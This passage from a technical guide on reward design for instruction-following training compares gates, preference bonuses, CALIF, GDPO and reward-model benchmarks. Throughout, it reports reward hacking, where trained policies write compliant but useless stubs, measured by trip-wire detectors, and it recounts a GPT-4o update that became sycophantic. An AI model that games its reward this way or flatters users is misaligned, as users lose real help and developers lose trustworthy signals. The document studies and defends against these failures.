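Like other all-or-nothing rewards, a gate also leaves many groups without a passing answer, and GRPO learns nothing from them.

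IFDecorator, by Guo and colleagues, uses a gate of this kind as its reward. Programs check the hard constraints, and a language model checks the soft ones against a list of questions. In a further check, called IntentCheck, a language model judges whether the answer does what the instruction intends. The model is instructed to fail the answer if it fails any one of several tests, including whether it covers the instruction's main objectives and whether its reasoning is coherent. The reward is 1 if the answer passes every check and 0 otherwise.

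To avoid groups with no passing answer, Guo and colleagues had a model write eight trial answers to each prompt and kept the prompt only if one to four of them met the constraints. They discarded 10,772 prompts on which none of the eight passed. When they trained without this filter on hard prompts, the IFEval score was 4.62 points lower. The filter makes a gate workable, but it removes the prompts where usefulness and compliance are hardest to combine.

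### What the trip wires measured

Guo and colleagues call their trap prompts trip wires. Each has one or more detectors, the programs that recognize a shortcut, and the hack rate is

hack rate = (trap prompts on which at least one detector fires) / (all trap prompts)

IntentCheck reduced this rate from 14.53 to 7.60 per cent. Guo and colleagues don't say which training run produced the first figure. The rate peaked at 65.74 per cent when they trained with scripts alone as the reward, so the benefit could look much larger or smaller depending on which run is used for comparison. One policy trained without IntentCheck was asked to identify the sentiment of a restaurant review, using capital letters and at least two phrases in italics, and answered "IT IS ITALIC TEXT OF TEXT IS SO TEXT OF THE DAY".

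A penalty on drift from the starting policy did not prevent the hacking. A 7-billion-parameter judge reduced the hack rate almost as much as a 32-billion-parameter one. But when Qwen2.5-7B was trained with itself as the smaller judge, its average on 12 general tests fell from 66.95 to 64.70, while with the larger judge it rose slightly to 67.18.

With the larger judge, the IFEval score rose from 72.64 to 83.73. Training without IntentCheck reached 90.0 but had a high hack rate, so the check seems to lower measured compliance somewhat. On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, the score rose from 18.32 to 30.72, which suggests that the answers also became more useful. However, the same model supplied the reward and scored WildBench, so the policy may partly have learned what that judge scores highly.

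### A bonus for quality

Pyatkin and colleagues keep the verifier's reward and adjust it with a general preference model. With V for the verifier's reward and S for the preference model's score, the final reward F is

F = V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7

F = V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7

F = V if V ≤ 0

The threshold is 7 because that is about the preference model's average score over a large set of answers. If A scores above 7 and C scores below it, the four rewards are 2, 0, 0.5 and 0.

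C therefore still earns more than B. In a group of A, B, C and D this does little harm, because A raises the average and C's advantage is −0.15. If a second answer like B replaces A, C is the only answer with a nonzero reward, and its advantage is +1.73. Such groups occur when full answers rarely meet the constraint, which is also when the drift towards stubs is strongest. Subtracting more than 1 instead of 0.5 would put C below B.

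If each constraint an answer meets adds 1 to V, the adjustment also matters less as the number of constraints grows. A useless answer that meets five constraints would get a reward of 4.5, more than the 3 for a good answer that meets two. The threshold is also the same for every prompt, although a preference model's scores are only comparable between answers to the same prompt. Nearly every answer may score above 7 on some prompts and hardly any on others.

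The results for Tülu 3 show a compromise.

| Policy | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Verifier reward only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Verifier reward with bonus or penalty | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The mixed reward avoided about 84 per cent of the loss on AlpacaEval 2, but it kept only about 45 per cent of the gain on IFEval and 24 per cent of the gain on IFBench. The training set-up may explain some of that difference. Pyatkin and colleagues report the mixed run after 1,100 steps with 8 answers per prompt. Their standard settings use 16 answers per prompt, and their runs took about a day for 2,000 steps.

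Guo and colleagues object that mixing in a preference model only trades instruction-following against general ability and does not remove the cause of the hacking. The table is consistent with that. But their own gate also lowered the IFEval score, and part of any such loss is desirable, because a policy that stops writing stubs will fail some constraints it used to pass.

### Counting compliance only in useful answers

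Pyatkin and colleagues reward quality only if the answer complies. The last rule in the first table instead rewards compliance only if the answer is useful. It gives A 0.875, B 0.5, D 0.125 and C 0. This is the order the reader chose, and no weighted sum can produce it. Because C comes last, training discourages it in any group that contains a better answer.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, recommend this form of rule for any pair of objectives where one is much easier than the other. They found that a policy often maximizes the easy reward regardless of the weights, and that even a large weight on the harder one may not help. With r₁ for the easier reward, r₂ for the harder one and t for a threshold, they replace r₁ by

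r₁ if r₂ ≥ t, otherwise 0

In the mathematics experiments, one reward was for correct answers and the other for staying within a length limit. Policies trained with the condition did better on the prioritized objective than policies trained with only a larger weight on it. Changing the weights also had more predictable effects when the condition was in place.

When a policy can comply by leaving out content, compliance is the easier reward to earn, so the compliance reward should be the conditional one. This applies even more strongly when the constraint is easy and the request is difficult. If the constraint is so hard that even stubs fail it, usefulness becomes the easier reward, and the policy may settle for answers like B. Whether that is acceptable depends on the user. If the answer goes to software that can read only five numbers, B is worthless and the gate is the better rule.

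The condition also makes the reward depend heavily on the usefulness output. If the model overrates an answer's usefulness by enough to cross the threshold, the answer gains the full compliance score as well. A gradual version, such as multiplying c by u, avoids this jump. The reward (u + c × u) / 2 gives 0.75 for A, 0.5 for B, 0.125 for D and 0 for C, which keeps the same order without needing a threshold.

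### A bonus for a plausible answer

The rules so far all require something that judges quality. CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), by Yoon and colleagues, uses the original policy instead. Verifier rewards omit the probability of the answer given the request alone, and CALIF restores this term, but only within limits.

Before training, the original policy writes two reference answers for each prompt, one to the full prompt and one to the request without its constraints. Yoon and colleagues then compute the average log-probability per token of both answers, as though the prompt had been the request alone. Call the result ℓ₀ for the answer to the full prompt and ℓ₁ for the answer to the bare request. During training they compute the same average, ℓ, for every new answer. With V for the share of constraints it meets, the reward is

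V if ℓ is below ℓ₀

V + 0.1 if ℓ is between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ and V is above 0

0 if ℓ is above ℓ₁, or if V is 0

Between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, the new answer is at least as plausible a reply to the request as the one the policy wrote before training. Above ℓ₁, it is more predictable than an ordinary reply, which may mean that it repeats stock phrases. Occasionally ℓ₀ is higher than ℓ₁, in which case there is no bonus and the reward is V up to ℓ₁ and 0 above it.

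Suppose that ℓ₀ is −1.6 and ℓ₁ is −0.9 for the prompt about the sky, and that A averages −1.2, B −1.0, C −6.0 and D −1.1. The rewards are then 1.1 for A, 0 for B, 1 for C and 0 for D. C's reward is nearly as high as A's. GRPO gives A an advantage of +1.09 and C an advantage of +0.90, so an update on this group reinforces both.

The small bonus matters more once most answers comply. In a group with four answers like A and four like C, the rewards are 1.1 and 1, and their standard deviation is only 0.05. GRPO divides by this standard deviation, so A has an advantage of +1 and C one of −1. Yoon and colleagues tried bonuses from 0.001 to 1, and all of them raised compliance while preserving quality. The division may help explain why the size of the bonus mattered so little.

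In one example from the paper, the user asks for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The original policy defined all four terms but left out the marks, and the judge rated the quality of its answer 5 out of 10. After training on the verifier reward alone, the policy wrote the marks and the four names without definitions, and scored 1. The CALIF policy wrote the marks and all four definitions, and scored 6.

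### What CALIF achieved

On average, CALIF raised compliance on IFBench to 34.64 per cent, gaining a little under half as much as the verifier reward did, and quality ended slightly above its starting level, at 4.59. On prompts where the original policy failed the constraint and the trained one passed, quality fell by 0.28 points with CALIF and by 2.05 with the verifier reward. In direct comparisons, the judge GPT-5.6 Sol preferred the CALIF answer in 1,065 of 1,500 pairs and the other answer in 222, and the rest were ties.

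In 45 comparisons with the original policies on ComplexBench and the two similar benchmarks, CALIF improved the score in 40, and the verifier reward improved it in 14. Three of the five comparisons in which CALIF didn't improve the score were on the measure of usefulness and factual accuracy, though the largest drop was less than a point. CALIF thus mostly preserved usefulness without increasing it, as one would expect from a method that uses the original policy's answers as its standard.

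Yoon and colleagues tested the parts of the method on the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B.

| Reward | Compliance | Quality | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Verifier only | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |
| Bonus that grows with likelihood | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |

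Without the lower limit, even an implausible answer earned the bonus, and the policy wrote stubs as it had under the verifier reward. Without the upper limit, the answers grew longer and worse. A bonus that simply grew with likelihood damaged quality the most. Only 17.7 per cent of adjacent token pairs in those answers were distinct, compared with 71.3 per cent before training.

The reference answers come from random sampling, so another sample would give different limits. To test how much this matters, Yoon and colleagues sampled eight answers of each kind and used the averages to construct a narrower and a wider range. Both ranges gave results close to the original, with quality scores of 4.04 and 4.00.

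With the drift penalty strong enough to preserve quality, compliance rose by less than 1 point, compared with 6.56 points for CALIF. CALIF also worked without a drift penalty.

### Likelihood compared with a judge

Yoon and colleagues also replaced the likelihood test with a judge. The policy earned the same bonus of 0.1 if it met at least one constraint and the judge rated its answer above that judge's average. One judge was the original policy, and the other was a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each cell gives compliance on IFBench, followed by quality.

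| Source of the bonus | Tülu 3 8B | Qwen3-4B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| CALIF | 29.78, 5.23 | 43.33, 4.95 |
| Original policy as judge | 28.11, 4.64 | 39.33, 5.23 |
| Larger model as judge | 26.89, 5.43 | 41.00, 5.32 |

CALIF had the highest compliance for both Tülu 3 and Qwen3, and the larger judge had the highest quality. The judges had an advantage on quality because they scored the training answers with the same instructions that GPT-5.6 Sol later used for the test. Across these and the other benchmarks, CALIF beat both judges on 10 of 11 measures for Tülu 3 and on 7 of 11 for Qwen3.

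One argument for CALIF is that it takes less compute than a judge. It needs at most one extra pass of the original policy over each answer, and training usually keeps that policy in memory anyway, whereas a judge has to write out a rating for every answer. A reward model's usefulness output would also take only one pass, but Yoon and colleagues didn't include one in the comparison.

Likelihood has limits that a usefulness score could avoid. A fluent but false explanation, such as that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea, could easily fall between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁. CALIF also gives no reward to a good, compliant answer that is more predictable than the reference, and it relies on the original policy to answer the request well. CALIF suits developers who have verifiers but no usefulness labels.

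### Setting weights from the labels

A developer who uses a weighted sum has to choose the weights. The HelpSteer2 team searched for weights that did well on a benchmark. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *ENCORE* that this risks overfitting to the benchmark and that the weights often need recalibrating for new data. They propose computing the weights from the ratings.

Their measure is entropy, which is low if nearly all answers get the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. With p for the share of answers that get each rating,

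H = −Σ p × log p

and the weight of each attribute is proportional to e^(−H/2), so attributes with more evenly spread ratings count for less.

The method was developed on safety data. Llama 3 70B rated about 70,000 pairs of answers on 10 rules, such as avoiding discrimination. Rules with higher entropy were less accurate at picking the answer that people preferred, and the correlation between entropy and accuracy was between −0.84 and −0.96, depending on the dataset. On RewardBench's safety tests, a reward model with weights based on entropy scored 88.5 per cent, compared with 85.5 for equal weights and 86.0 for weights that a trained network set for each prompt.

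The method seems risky for compliance and usefulness because their rating scales differ, whereas all 10 safety rules produced the same kind of rating. If half of the answers comply, the entropy of compliance is 0.69. If usefulness ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 4, their entropy is 1.61. The weights are then 0.61 for compliance and 0.39 for usefulness, so C scores 0.61 and B scores 0.39. Usefulness gets less weight only because its scale has more levels.

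Entropy also doesn't measure unreliability. If someone gives every answer a 4, the ratings have an entropy of 0 and would get the largest weight, even though they contain no information. Li and colleagues prove that training with the Bradley–Terry loss gives little weight to a "maximally entropic" rule, but they define such a rule as one that doesn't rate better answers higher. Evenly spread ratings also have high entropy, and they can still rank every answer correctly.

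It is more direct to fit the weights to the raters' overall preferences, using the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs that the reward model has not seen. The formula can include a product:

reward = a × c + b × u + d × c × u

With a = 0.1, b = 1 and d = 1, the rewards are 1.6 for A, 1 for B, 0.1 for C and 0.25 for D. The product term makes compliance worth more in a useful answer, and the data determine how much more. Because there are only three weights, a few hundred well-chosen pairs would probably be enough to fit them, provided that many are like A and B and many are like C and D.

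### Setting a target instead of a weight

Constrained optimization replaces the choice of weights with a choice of target. The developer might ask for the most useful answers possible, on condition that at least 80 per cent comply. The standard method uses the reward

u + λ × c

and adjusts λ during training. After each batch it adds a small multiple of the shortfall to λ, and it never lets λ fall below 0. If the target is 80 per cent, 60 per cent of answers comply and the multiple is 0.5, λ rises by 0.1. Once compliance exceeds the target, λ falls again.

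For the answers about the sky, A scores above B once λ exceeds 0.25, and C scores above B once λ exceeds 1. An overly ambitious target can therefore raise λ so high that stubs score above good explanations. At that point, the developer should stop training and either lower the target or provide easier prompts.

Reversing the roles, so that the policy maximizes compliance while average usefulness stays at its starting level, can leave some answers useless, although it seems safer. If that level is 3, a policy could meet it by writing excellent answers, worth 4, to three prompts in four and stubs, worth 0, to the rest. A usefulness threshold on each answer would prevent this.

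### Normalizing each score separately

GRPO's normalization also affects how the scores combine. Liu and colleagues point out that adding the scores before normalizing the total discards information. Suppose a group has two answers, each given two scores of 0 or 1. If one answer totals 0 and the other totals 1, their advantages are −1 and +1. If the second answer totals 2 instead, the advantages are the same, although the difference in quality is greater.

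Their method, GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization), normalizes each score within the group before adding:

advantage = Σ weight × (score − group mean of that score) / group standard deviation of that score

In the second case the advantages are now −2 and +2. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that they don't grow with the number of scores.

With equal weights, GDPO gives the four answers about the sky scores of +1.63 (A), +0.26 (B), −0.26 (C) and −1.63 (D) before the final step. B and C no longer tie, because usefulness varies less than compliance in this group, so dividing by its smaller standard deviation gives it more influence.

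That influence changes from group to group. For example, a group of 16 answers to a prompt with a hard constraint might contain one row of digits that complies, eight excellent explanations that don't, and seven fair explanations, with a usefulness of 2, that don't either. Because only one answer complies, the standard deviation of compliance is only 0.24, so GDPO magnifies the compliance score. The row of digits gets an advantage of +1.51 and each excellent explanation gets +0.67, whereas ordinary GRPO with an equal-weight average would give both +0.88. GDPO therefore needs a rule like conditional compliance, which removes the digits' compliance score before the normalization.

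Liu and colleagues also overstate what GDPO preserves. In their example, three answers each earn one point, the first two on one score and the third on the other. They say that GDPO gives these answers non-zero advantages, but with equal weights the two normalized scores cancel exactly, so every advantage is zero. The same happens when a group contains only compliant stubs and equally good explanations that break the constraint. Favouring the explanations then requires unequal weights.

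GDPO still did better in experiments than adding the scores first. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools, with one score for correct calls and another for the required format, and repeated the training five times. GDPO reached higher values on both scores. A simpler fix, GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, matched GDPO on correctness, but the model never learned the format. In mathematics, correctness began to fall after about 400 steps under GRPO but kept rising under GDPO. Accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, was up to 6.3 per cent higher with GDPO than with GRPO for a small DeepSeek-R1 model and 2.3 per cent higher for Qwen3-4B.

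Other papers quickly adopted the method. *APE* (2026) uses it to train a model that improves prompts for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it for a search agent. But usefulness is harder to score than the correctness of a tool call or a sum, because it comes from a learned reward model whose scores are noisy. If all the answers in a group are about equally useful, their scores have a small standard deviation, and dividing by it turns the reward model's small errors into advantages as large as those from real differences in usefulness.

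### When a new signal weakens an old one

Adding a score changes the influence of every score already in the reward. Suppose the old reward has a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and a developer adds an unrelated score with a standard deviation of 2. The total has a standard deviation of about 2.24, so after GRPO's normalization, a given difference in the old reward has only 45 per cent of its former effect, even though the old reward's weight hasn't changed.

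In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. In a post that May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

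The new signal was reasonable, since a thumbs-down often means something went wrong, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI didn't publish the formula or the weights, so outsiders can't tell how much of the effect came from user ratings. The same could happen to usefulness if a developer adds scores for format, tone and length to a reward that had balanced it against compliance. Before training on the new total, the developer can rescore a fixed set of answers with it and check whether stubs like C have moved up.

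## Testing the reward model and the policy trained on it

Scoring a fixed set of answers with a reward model takes minutes, while testing a policy means training it first. A developer needs both tests, because a reward model can do well on a benchmark and training a policy on it can still give poor results.

### Picking the answer that complies

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six domains. One domain, Precise Instruction Following, tests whether a reward model recognizes compliance. Each of its 160 prompts is a real user's request with a constraint from IFBench's list added. In one, the user asks for the root meaning of "politics", and the added constraint is that every sentence must end with an emoji. Each prompt has four answers, only one of which meets the constraint according to a verifier. The reward model passes if it scores that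 answer highest. Guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time.

All four answers to a prompt come from the same language model, so they are about equally good apart from whether they follow the constraint. Malik and colleagues chose this design because these prompts have two aims, and nobody can say in advance whether a poor answer that complies is better than a good one that doesn't. If a weak model had written the compliant answer and a strong model the others, the correct choice would be debatable.

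Taking all four answers from the same source also prevents the reward model from favouring one because of where it came from. In a separate experiment, reward models slightly favoured text from the language model they were built on.

They removed the strictest constraints on individual words, such as requiring each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet, because meeting them lowered the quality of answers too much. They also checked by hand that meeting a constraint hadn't otherwise made the compliant answer worse.

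| Reward model or judge | Precise Instruction Following | Average of all six domains |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | 66.3 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a judge | 61.9 | 79.5 |
| LMUnit (72B) | 54.4 | 82.1 |
| Claude Opus 4, as a judge | 41.9 | 76.5 |
| Malik and colleagues' own model (70B) | 41.9 | 76.1 |
| Malik and colleagues' own model (8B) | 44.4 | 72.8 |

Precise Instruction Following is the lowest of the six scores for all 21 models in the paper's main table. The judges date from 2025, so current ones may do much better. With 160 prompts, each score has a sampling error of about 4 points, so the gap between the last two rows is too small to be meaningful.

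### A test that a verifier would pass

The verifier that labelled these answers would score 100 per cent on the test, yet policies trained on verifier rewards learned to write stubs. A high score shows that a reward model recognizes compliance, but not how it scores a compliant answer that is useless, or whether it ranks that answer above a good one that misses the constraint. The four answers are about equally useful, so a reward model can pass with any positive weight on compliance, however large. The benchmark also lacks the word constraints on which verifier rewards reduced quality most.

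A developer can fill the gap by testing the reward model on held-out pairs of answers that differ in usefulness. The table shows how three faulty reward models would do on such pairs. The pairs use the answers about the sky, and the preferences are those of the reader who wanted to understand it. A′ is answer A with one number removed, and K is 300 words of repeated keywords with exactly five numbers.

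| Better answer | Worse answer | Scores only compliance | Scores only usefulness | Scores only length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | Tie | Right | Right |
| B | D | Tie | Right | Right |
| A | A′ | Right | Tie | Right |
| A | B | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| D | C | Wrong | Right | Right |
| A | K | Tie | Right | Wrong |

The model that scores only length and the model that scores only usefulness each get four of the six pairs right. Overall accuracy would not distinguish the two models, so the developer should report accuracy separately for each kind of pair.

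B and C are the most useful pair for testing a model with separate outputs. The usefulness output should score B higher, and the compliance output should score C higher. If both outputs reflect the same general impression of quality, one of them must get this pair wrong.

The worse answers should come from real policies where possible. When Malik and colleagues built their test of factual accuracy, they found that reward models spotted deliberately planted errors more easily than errors models made naturally. Hand-written stubs may also be too easy to spot.

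### Checking that the test isolates compliance

General quality can affect the results of a test meant to measure something else, even when the test is carefully designed. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of answers in which both are good but only one suits a particular user. People rated 5,660 answers from 1 to 5. On the user's criteria, the intended winners averaged between 4.84 and 4.93 in the three subject areas, and the losers between 1.44 and 1.49. But the winners were also rated 0.4 to 0.7 points more helpful, so the claim that the pairs differ only in personal fit is too strong.

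Most of the reward models in the main comparison did not receive the user's profile, so they had no direct information about what the user wanted. The best of them, Gemini 3 Flash, still picked the intended answer up to 75.94 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Ma and colleagues attribute such results to overlap between the personal criteria and what people like in general.

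A developer can use the same idea to check a compliance test, by removing the constraint from the prompt and scoring the answers again. With four answers per prompt, accuracy should fall to about 25 per cent. If it stays at 40 per cent, the compliant answers are recognizable for some other reason, such as better writing.

### Style and correctness in RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024) tests whether style can outweigh substance in a reward model's scores. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and one with an error, then produced three versions of each: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every version of the correct answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons. In the hard comparisons, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

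The leading model at the time, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, scored 89.0 per cent when the correct answer had the more elaborate style and 74.7 when the styles matched. In the hard comparisons it scored 46.6, slightly worse than guessing.

In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it false. It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the false sentence.

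Models have improved since these scores were published, but another of the results is still relevant to multi-attribute models. Liu and colleagues plotted the correctness and verbosity scores that Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter attribute model gave. The correctness scores separated good answers from bad ones on safety prompts, but in mathematics and code the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. An output named "correctness" can therefore work in one subject and fail in another, so a developer should test each output on every kind of prompt the policy will see.

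The grid of comparisons also works with compliance in place of style. To test the usefulness output, the developer sorts pairs of answers into four groups by whether the more useful answer complies and whether the less useful one does. If accuracy drops only where the less useful answer complies and the more useful one doesn't, compliance is raising the usefulness score.

### What the model's internal representation contains

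A reward model might lack information about an attribute, or it might have the information and fail to use it. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MRMBench, a benchmark that helps investigate this. It trains a linear classifier to predict a human label for an attribute from the frozen reward model's representation of each answer. If the classifier succeeds on new answers, the representation contains information about that attribute. The benchmark covers six attributes, harmlessness and the five from HelpSteer, so it does not test for compliance.

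On the easier version, with two labels per attribute, the best 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 79.6 per cent over the six attributes. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model with no reward training, averaged 75.2, so most of what the classifiers detect is present before reward training. Five of the reward models have the same score on complexity, 90.9, probably because their classifiers gave nearly every answer the most common label. Huo and colleagues report that MRMBench scores correlate strongly with how well policies do after PPO training.

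A developer could easily add a compliance test, since verifiers supply the labels. The data should pair the same answer with different constraints, such as "exactly five numbers" in one prompt and "exactly six" in another. Otherwise the classifier may learn what compliant answers usually look like instead of how to check each answer against its prompt.

A reward model can represent an attribute without its reward depending on it. To test for dependence, the developer can change the attribute in an answer and see what happens to the score. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to rewrite one of two answers along a single attribute, such as verbosity or avoiding the question, and checked whether the reward model's preference flipped. In an example about school exams, a vaguer version of the preferred answer scored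 lower but still won, while a version that encouraged cheating lost.

Jiang and colleagues tested only small, older reward models, so their method is more useful here than their results. A developer could apply it to the sky prompt by comparing A with B, then removing A's content in stages while keeping its five numbers. The stage at which B first scores higher shows how much usefulness A can lose before its compliance no longer makes up for the loss. If B never scores higher, even when only A's digits remain, training will reward the policy for writing stubs.

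### From benchmark scores to trained policies

Malik and colleagues also tested whether their benchmark predicts how well a reward model performs in use. For best-of-N selection, they had a version of Tülu 3 write 16 answers to each prompt from seven existing tests, then had each of 113 reward models pick one. The correlation between benchmark scores and the resulting test scores was 0.87. It was weaker for IFEval, the only one of the seven that tests instruction-following.

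They then used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 over nine tests. The table shows four of the reward models.

| Starting model and training data of the reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same starting model as the policy, similar prompts | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Same starting model, similar prompts | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
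| Same starting model, different prompts | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, similar and different prompts | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The reward model in the last row has the highest benchmark score of the 17 and was the best at picking answers, but the policy trained on it hardly improved. Among reward models that shared the policy's starting model and prompts, one that scored 50 on the benchmark was about as good for training the policy as one that scored 68. Very low scores did predict bad results. One of the reward models deliberately trained on reversed preferences scored 6.1 and brought the policy down to 38.0.

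One likely reason for the difference is that best-of-N selection picks from the answers of a fixed policy, whereas PPO keeps moving the policy towards answers unlike any the reward model has seen. RM-Bench scores also predicted PPO results only moderately. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 using four reward models, and chance alone would produce a correlation that strong about 7 per cent of the time.

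A developer can use benchmarks to reject bad reward models, but shouldn't choose between decent ones by score alone. Malik and colleagues advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring model rather than using the model itself. For a reward model that scores compliance and usefulness, that means starting from the same language model as the policy and labelling answers to prompts like the policy's.

Best-of-N selection is also a good way to preview what training would reward. An untrained policy seldom writes stubs, so the developer should add one stub to every 15 ordinary answers and count how often the reward model scores it highest. A random choice would be the stub about 6 per cent of the time. A higher rate is a reason to fix the reward before starting reinforcement learning.

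### Measuring compliance and usefulness on the same answers

Developers often test a trained policy only for compliance. Yoon and colleagues point out that several developers' technical reports rate instruction-following only by IFBench compliance, as does Artificial Analysis, which publishes widely used model comparisons.

The invented results below show what such a score can hide. A developer tests a policy on 100 prompts before and after training. A verifier checks each answer, and raters score its usefulness from 0 to 4, with 3 or 4 counting as useful.

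| Verifier's result, before → after | Prompts | Average usefulness, before → after | Useful and compliant answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass → pass | 25 | 3.2 → 2.0 | 22 → 12 |
| Fail → pass | 25 | 3.0 → 1.0 | 0 → 5 |
| Pass → fail | 5 | 3.0 → 2.8 | 4 → 0 |
| Fail → fail | 45 | 2.8 → 2.6 | 0 → 0 |
| All | 100 | 2.96 → 2.06 | 26 → 17 |

Compliance rises from 30 to 50 per cent, but the number of answers that are both compliant and useful falls from 26 to 17. This joint count is the best single figure to report, because a policy can't raise it by giving up one aim for the other.

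In a breakdown of this kind by Yoon and colleagues, IF-RLVR lowered quality by 2.05 points where the answer went from failing to passing and by 1.26 points where it passed both before and after training. Having to meet a hard constraint may explain part of the first drop, but much less of the second.

Policies write different answers each time, so some prompts will change group by luck. If a policy complies with a constraint 30 per cent of the time, two runs of it will go from fail to pass on 21 per cent of prompts with no training in between. Comparing two runs of the original policy shows how many of these changes are noise. Two training methods also put different prompts into each group, so to compare their losses fairly, the developer should use prompts on which both policies went from fail to pass.

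The verifier's settings must stay the same throughout. IFBench has a strict score and a loose score. Pyatkin and colleagues compute the loose score after removing an answer's first or last line and some font markup. A policy that learns to drop an opening line such as "Here is your answer" could raise its strict score without changing anything that matters.

### With and without the constraint

Usefulness can fall after training because the policy has become worse at answering or because it sacrifices more usefulness to meet constraints. To tell these apart, the developer sends the policy each request with and without its constraint, both before and after training.

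Suppose the original policy averages 3.4 on prompts without constraints and 2.9 on prompts with them, a drop of 0.5 points. If the trained policy averages 3.3 and 1.9, the drop has grown to 1.4 while general ability has barely changed. A reward that gives usefulness more weight on constrained prompts might fix this. If the trained policy instead averages 2.4 and 1.9, the drop is still 0.5, but the policy has become worse on both kinds of prompt. The training probably then needs to include ordinary prompts too.

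The same ratings can also show whether a model prioritizes the constraints or the request. Pyatkin and colleagues measured the correlation between compliance and a judge's quality ratings in four existing models. The correlation was highest for Tülu 3 70B and most negative for Qwen2.5-72B, and they concluded that the Qwen model tends to focus on the constraints rather than the request.

### Length and repetition

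Length and repetition are easy to compute for every answer, so a developer can track them throughout training. Yoon and colleagues measure repetition as the share of adjacent token pairs that are distinct. An answer that repeats the same five keywords 100 times contains 499 adjacent pairs of words, but only five of them are distinct, or about 1 per cent. The row of digits in answer C repeats nothing and scores 100 per cent, so a developer can't detect stubs with this measure but can detect them by their length.

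If the policy's answers get shorter and contain little repetition, they may be too brief to be useful. If they get longer and more repetitive, they may be padded. Longer texts naturally repeat more word pairs, so the developer should compare answers of similar length or measure repetition only in the first 100 words of each.

Average length can also mislead. If half of the answers shrink from 200 words to 20 and the other half grow from 200 to 380, the average stays at 200. It is better to count the answers that are both very short and highly rewarded, as Goldstein and colleagues did. Some of these will be fine, since the right answer to a yes/no question is short, but a sudden increase in their number is a reason to read them.

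### The judge's instructions

Most of the quality figures for trained policies come from a language model acting as a judge. Yoon and colleagues print the judge's prompt, which they adapted from Pyatkin and colleagues. The judge has to give one score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and "how well it conforms to the constraints". The last criterion is a flaw in the prompt, because the researchers removed the added constraint from the request that the judge sees.

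It is hard to say which way this biases the results. Many requests contain their own requirements, such as that a summary be one sentence long, and the judge will probably count those. When a request has none, the judge may ignore the criterion. The flaw could affect small differences between policies.

Creativity is another doubtful criterion, because a reader who wants to understand the sky wouldn't mind a plain, correct explanation that isn't original.

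The simplest fix is to delete both criteria, ask only how well the answer serves the request, and describe what each score means. The developer should then rate a sample of old answers with both versions of the prompt. If the policies rank in a different order under the new version, the earlier ranking depended on the prompt's wording.

As Malik and colleagues also found, judges that rate answers one at a time often give several of them the same score. Comparing two answers directly avoids this, but the order of the answers can then affect the result. Yoon and colleagues therefore showed each pair to the judge twice, in both orders, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. With W wins, T ties and L losses, they report

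adjusted win rate = (W + 0.5 × T) / (W + T + L)

CALIF was compared with IF-RLVR in this way. A developer would also want to compare the trained policy with the original to see whether training made the answers worse.

The judge should come from a different model family than the policy and shouldn't be the model that supplied the reward. Rescoring a few answers like A and C in every test shows whether the judge has changed since the previous test.

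### What people should check

Trip-wire prompts catch only shortcuts that somebody has thought of, and judges can share a blind spot with the reward model. People need to read some of the answers, and a purely random sample would spend most of their time on answers that haven't changed. A better audit draws from several groups:

- Pairs of old and new answers to prompts that the trained policy passes, some that the original policy failed and some that it also passed. The rater sees the request without the constraint and doesn't know which answer is new.
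- Very short answers with a high reward.
- Answers on which the judge and the reward model's usefulness output disagree most.
- Answers to constraints on individual words, where the loss of quality has been largest.
- Some of the verifier's passes and failures, to find cases where the program counts differently from a person.
- A small random sample of everything else.

About 100 answers from a group give a rough estimate. If people find 30 of them useless, the true share in that group is probably between 21 and 39 per cent. To estimate the share for the whole test, the developer has to weight each group by its size in the test, because the audit deliberately oversamples suspicious answers.

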